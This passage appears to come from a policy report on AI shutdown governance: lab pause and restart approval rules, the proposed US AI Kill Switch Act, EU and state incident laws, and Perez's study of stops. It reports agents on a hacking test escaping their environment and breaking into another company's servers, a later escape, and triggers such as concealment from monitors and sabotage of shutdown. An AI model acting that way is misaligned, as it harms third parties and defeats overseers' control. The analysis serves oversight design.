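A lab should promise in writing that a pause ordered in good faith will not count against anyone's pay or promotion, and should judge the pause by what the person who ordered it knew at the time. Such promises do not always hold. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that employees have occasionally suffered retaliation for using official dissent channels, although most of the agencies concerned formally prohibit it. US law offers limited help. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they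 reasonably fear death or serious injury, but the ruling does not give an employee the right to halt a whole project.

Independent review and anonymity can add some protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical disagreements to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt this process and let a representative argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous. To deal with abuse, a lab still needs to know who ordered a pause, but it can restrict access to the name. Rosenbacke and colleagues would show objectors' names to the independent supervisor but leave them out of the public summary.

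An automatic pause also helps because nobody has to take personal responsibility for starting it. When OpenAI's 30 minutes run out, a nervous employee can cite the rule as the reason for the pause.

### Absent keyholders

Rules that require agreement work badly when people are hard to reach. Suppose a lab can reach each of three people in time in 80 per cent of emergencies, and each person reached responds correctly 90 per cent of the time. If any one of them may stop the run, it will be stopped in about 98 per cent of emergencies. The figure falls to 81 per cent if two must agree and 37 per cent if all three must.

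When someone needed to approve a restart is absent, the danger is lower because the run stays paused, but the delay can be expensive. If a restart needs one person from each of three teams, and the lab can reach each of them 80 per cent of the time, it can assemble the group only about half the time. One deputy in each team raises this to 88 per cent, and two deputies raise it to 98 per cent. The deputies need the same training as the people they replace. The Air Force's ban on teams of two interim-certified people suggests that a lab should not let a group of only inexperienced deputies approve a restart.

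Practice can shorten the wait. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises in which staff try to deliver such a message within ten minutes. A lab could hold similar drills at night and at weekends, including one in which the main approver does not answer.

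Pausing the system by default when a timer runs out covers cases where nobody responds to an alert. Some trains work similarly: the driver must keep a hand on a lever, and the train stops if the driver lets go. A known weakness is that a driver can hold the lever without paying attention. Staff could defeat a timer in the same way by acknowledging an alert without investigating it. The timer should therefore keep running until someone records a decision to continue and the reasons for it.

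### Approvals without scrutiny

Approvers may sign whatever a colleague has already signed, especially when they receive many requests and nearly all of them are harmless. If two of the three copy the third, the chance of approving an unsafe restart rises from 0.1 per cent back to 10 per cent. The record would still show three signatures, so the decision would look much safer than it was.

To make it harder for approvers to copy each other, each can record what they checked and how they would vote before seeing anyone else's answer. The lab can also occasionally send test requests that a careful approver should refuse. Someone who approves several of these needs more time or better information, or should be moved to another role.

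Another safeguard is to assign one person to argue against each restart. The Catholic Church long employed an official called the devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. After it stripped the office of its power in 1983, John Paul II canonised more saints than any earlier pope, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This suggests that the objections had been holding some candidates back, though it does not show that the later decisions were worse.

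The person who keeps the approval record should not be one of the approvers. An approver who can edit the record could add a missing signature later or remove a colleague's objection. The U.S. Air Force applied a similar principle to tamper-evident seals in 2013, when it required that the people who stored and accounted for the seals not be the ones who installed them.

AI systems are fast and always available, and they could usefully check a restart request for missing evidence. If a lab also used them as approvers, two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be little better than a single approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare one model checking another to a legal case with a single witness.

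### What the labs have published

Parts of this design already appear in AI companies' documents, such as Anthropic's 2024 plan for a second employee to approve access to model weights and OpenAI's August rule on severe alerts. Anthropic's earlier scaling policy also gave some decisions to two executives together, but two executives are less independent than separate teams.

Neither company's account of its 2026 pauses describes a rule requiring several people from separate teams to approve a restart, the deletion of records or the disabling of a stop system. Both may have unpublished internal rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no lab had yet described who outside the company could stop anything.

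Under one proposal, each lab would publish who holds each power, who can override that person, and who must be told about the override. It would also have to name a decision-maker, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a figure that others can check, and provide evidence that someone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation. A lab that has done neither should say so, since an untested stop would count only as a claim.

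## Laws on ordering a shutdown and preserving the evidence

No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running, so a lab that publishes who can stop its models does so by choice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, policies and frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. A bill now before Congress would partly address coordination and preservation.

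### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover a company that runs an AI system if developing the system used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to outside customers, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services would be exempt, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year.

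Within 90 days of enactment, DHS would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Training is not on the list, but an order to stop inference would halt reinforcement learning, which needs the model's output.

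The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any required action proportionate to the incident, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company's own staff would carry out the order because DHS would have no direct access to the developer's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. That means one of the following:

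- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct the developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

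Only the second requires a minimum level of harm, so DHS could act on concealment or loss of control before anyone was hurt. It could not act on a warning that one of these events was about to happen.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a system at the revenue threshold. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. The bill's text has no provision making developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reported that it would. The text also has no test for lifting an order,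 so a company could not know in advance what it had to show before restarting.

### Whether the bill would have reached the July intrusion

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. There is good reason to doubt it, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, and the bill counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's definition of loss of control repeats the exclusion.

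DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The agents had left their environment and broken into another company's servers. But the bill applies that condition only to red-teaming. It doesn't define "other structured testing", and a set of 898 hacking tasks is a structured test in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's reading would fit the bill's wording slightly better, though DHS's would fit its purpose. If DHS won that argument, the loss-of-control trigger would easily apply, since nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

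The main model behind the attack was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. The text is less clear, because release is part of the definition of a covered company but not of a covered technology. OpenAI could qualify as a covered company through the models it sells, and DHS could then argue that an order may apply to any OpenAI system that cost enough to develop, released or not. OpenAI described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model might have met the $100 million test.

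The drafters probably did not have the July intrusion in mind when they wrote the exclusion, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part. The date also weakens the criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Congress could close the gap by exempting only what happens inside the test environment, so that the exemption ends when a system reaches someone else's network.

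Even with that fix, an order would probably have come too late to help in July. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 4 August. By then, it had already shut the research model down.

### What the bill would preserve

Once DHS issues an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry "as soon as practicable". The bill does not define telemetry, which usually means data that a system sends out about its own operation. It might include agents' transcripts and network logs, or little more than usage figures. The bill also does not mention the memory of running machines, which the company could lose by obeying the order.

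The duty also begins only when DHS issues an order. A lab that voluntarily stopped a model and wiped the machines the next day would not breach it, even if DHS issued an order a week later. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes the bill as requiring companies to preserve forensic records, but this is true only once DHS has issued an order. DHS could audit the company and inspect its premises, but it could examine only what had survived. The duty would be more useful if it began when the company became aware of an incident and if it explicitly covered transcripts, logs, and any snapshots that staff could take without prolonging the harm.

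### Prospects in Congress

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. A copy of PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* page from late October lists 12 cosponsors, ten of them Democrats. Lieu wants the House to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and Lieu is part of the House leadership.

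Some Republicans, including Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, have said that developers should have to keep a kill switch. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut their systems down. Kennedy wants the companies to control the switch without government involvement. Giella adds that President Trump promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

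### The EU's rule on altering a system after an incident

The European Union has passed a rule that protects evidence, but it does not apply yet and will cover few of the systems in a research lab. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it (European Commission, *Article 73*). Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in any way that alters the system and may affect a later evaluation of the causes (quoted in Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*).

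High-risk systems are those used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent taking a hacking test does not legally become a high-risk system just because it is dangerous. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines a serious incident to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

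The Act's 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as applying to the Act's third chapter, but Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in the ninth. However, Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same postponed dates for incident reporting: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

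The restriction allows an urgent stop. It applies to investigations, and the provider has to notify the authorities but does not need their permission. If an AI system that helps run a power network begins disconnecting substations, the operator can suspend it immediately, which leaves its weights, settings and logs as they were, and telephone the authority afterwards. Other parts of the Act support this reading. People must be able to halt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, and organisations using one must suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Those duties would make little sense if Article 73 made staff wait before stopping a system.

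Repairs are a harder case because engineers who retrain the system or reinstall its machines to restore power may destroy evidence that investigators need. The engineers could argue that the restriction does not apply because they were repairing the system, not investigating it. A careful company would not rely on this argument, and would copy the system and send the authority a short notice before starting the repair. The notice need not take long, because the Act lets a provider file an incomplete report first.

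### General-purpose models in the EU

Separate rules cover the models that the leading labs develop. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers report those incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and to report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay".

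A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within 5 days, a death within 10 days and other serious harm within 15 days. They also agree to keep incident documentation for at least five years. The record-keeping commitment is closer to a duty to preserve evidence than anything in the American laws, but it covers the data a company gathers for its reports and does not clearly require anyone to copy a machine's memory before wiping it.

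Under Article 93, the Commission may also request that a provider reduce a model's risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. It can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so the power suits a danger that lasts for weeks. The power applies to what companies supply to others, and the Act generally exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The Commission might therefore have been able to act on GPT-5.6 Sol after July, but probably not on the research model behind most of the agents.

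### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred.

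The table applies each deadline to a lab that learned on 20 July that its agents had broken into another company, assuming each law was in force and covered the incident.

| Rule | Time to report | Report due by | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | 4 August | Weights and telemetry, once DHS issues an order |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Incident documentation, for five years |
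| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 4 August | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July | Unredacted safety documents |

It is doubtful whether SB 53 would have covered the July intrusion. The law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of what the agents did could fit that description, though the catastrophe requirement is demanding. California's exception for tests is narrower than the federal bill's, because it covers only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception would probably not have applied.

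Neither state's law specifically requires a lab to preserve transcripts or weights after an incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for others to repeat them, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to largely follow California's law, which has no such requirement.

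These deadlines all start when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so they do not help if staff dismiss the first alert. After the alert of 27 June, for example, no deadline would have started unless OpenAI's responders had recognised the agents' conduct as an incident.

Congress may also override the state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

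### Earlier and foreign shutdown rules

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training itself, the model and any modified versions they controlled. The bill would therefore have dealt more directly than the federal bill with research models that a company never meant to release, and with the derived models that OpenAI took until late July to stop.

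South Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it. China included AI risks in its national emergency response plan in 2025, but the plan organises the work of government bodies and does not settle who in a lab may halt a model. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May that would let the government switch off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*.

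### Missing ability or missing authority

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional problem sound like an engineering one. A working stop needs a technical way to interrupt the system, somebody with authority to use it, an agreed standard of evidence, and a rule about whose knowledge counts. An escalator's stop button meets all these conditions simply, because anyone can see the danger and press the button. Yet in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in it, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later.

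Perez had language models from two labs independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to find out what is usually missing when a system isn't stopped. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, what was missing varied with the kind of harm. Somebody usually had a practical way to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, but no clear authority to use it. In cases involving physical harm or agents, people mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system.

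The second finding supports the part of the federal bill that would require companies to keep a working way to stop their systems, since a shutdown order is useless if the company cannot carry it out. But the database contains only reported incidents, and Perez relied on language models to judge what could have happened in each. His physical cases include vehicles and robots, which differ a good deal from AI agents running in a lab's own data centre.

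OpenAI's case in July fits neither category well. Its staff were able to stop the evaluation when they decided to on 19 July, and nothing suggests they lacked legal authority over their own computers. They had received a warning by 27 June but judged that it did not justify a stop, and during the attack they did not know what was happening. In Perez's terms, they lacked an agreed standard of evidence and a way to bring together what different teams knew. A law that required only a shutdown switch would not have fixed either problem.

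Perez would require a means of stopping at every point where an agentic system can be halted, a public emergency power over computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. He would also have society prepare for stops that fail, with backup channels and ways to repair the damage. He compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and claims that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a running model. xAI's framework, which he did not compare, does mention a full shutdown, although it leaves the decision to the company. His October draft also came a month before OpenAI announced Control Room.

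### Government orders or the lab's own judgement

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He is probably right about the first hours, because DHS would have to learn of the incident, decide that it met the definition and consult two other officials. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours.

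The lab also knows more at that stage, because it has the transcripts and network logs. It can tell which job to stop, while an official with little information might halt a whole service. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports such a law in principle but told Computer Weekly that detection is the bottleneck. He said it is still unsettled who would decide, how quickly they would have to act, and what would happen if a mistaken alert shut down an essential service. He also warned that criminals might steal the switch or fake an order, so companies would need a reliable way to check that an order came from DHS.

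Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wants lawmakers to concentrate on mandatory monitoring. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take over computers in July, although OpenAI could still stop them. Monitoring would have addressed the main failure that month better than a kill switch would have. The two work together, though. In September, OpenAI's monitors detected an escape quickly, but by one report its kill switch did not work.

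Thierer also objects that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. This could happen under the bill because it would require companies to maintain a shutdown capability but not to test it. DHS could require timed drills when it writes the rules. Supporters quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, expect the opposite. They think developers who can reliably shut down their agents will win customers in riskier markets, but they offer no evidence.

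A recent case illustrates the fear that governments could abuse shutdown powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards, but it never published the directive or disclosed a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known. Access was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method.

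The case shows that a government can act within hours and without disclosing its grounds. It strengthens the argument for a statute, because the government acted without a law designed for the purpose. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a proportionate order, a report to Congress and a route to court. However, its definition of loss of control is too broad. Read literally, it covers any agent that pursues an unintended goal outside a test, which agents often do in small ways. Congress could limit the power to issue orders to incidents that create a credible risk of serious harm. A deadline for a judge to review each order would also be safer than automatic expiry, which might let a dangerous system restart because nobody renewed the order in time.

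If everything is left to the lab, the people who decide on a shutdown may lose money or status by ordering one. Governments have conflicts of interest too. Reason notes that the US government has taken ownership stakes in technology firms, and Guthrie opposes a general pause partly because China would not join it. Officials who want an American lab to win may be as reluctant to stop it as its executives are.

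A workable division would leave the first stop to whoever is on duty at the lab. The government would use its power when a lab refuses to stop, hides an incident or wants to restart after a serious one. Public officials can contribute most to the decision to restart, because the system is already paused, which gives them time to read the evidence, and because the lab is then under the most pressure to resume. The Kill Switch Act would give officials a say in a restart only if DHS had ordered the stop, so it would not cover any of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic chose for themselves in 2026.
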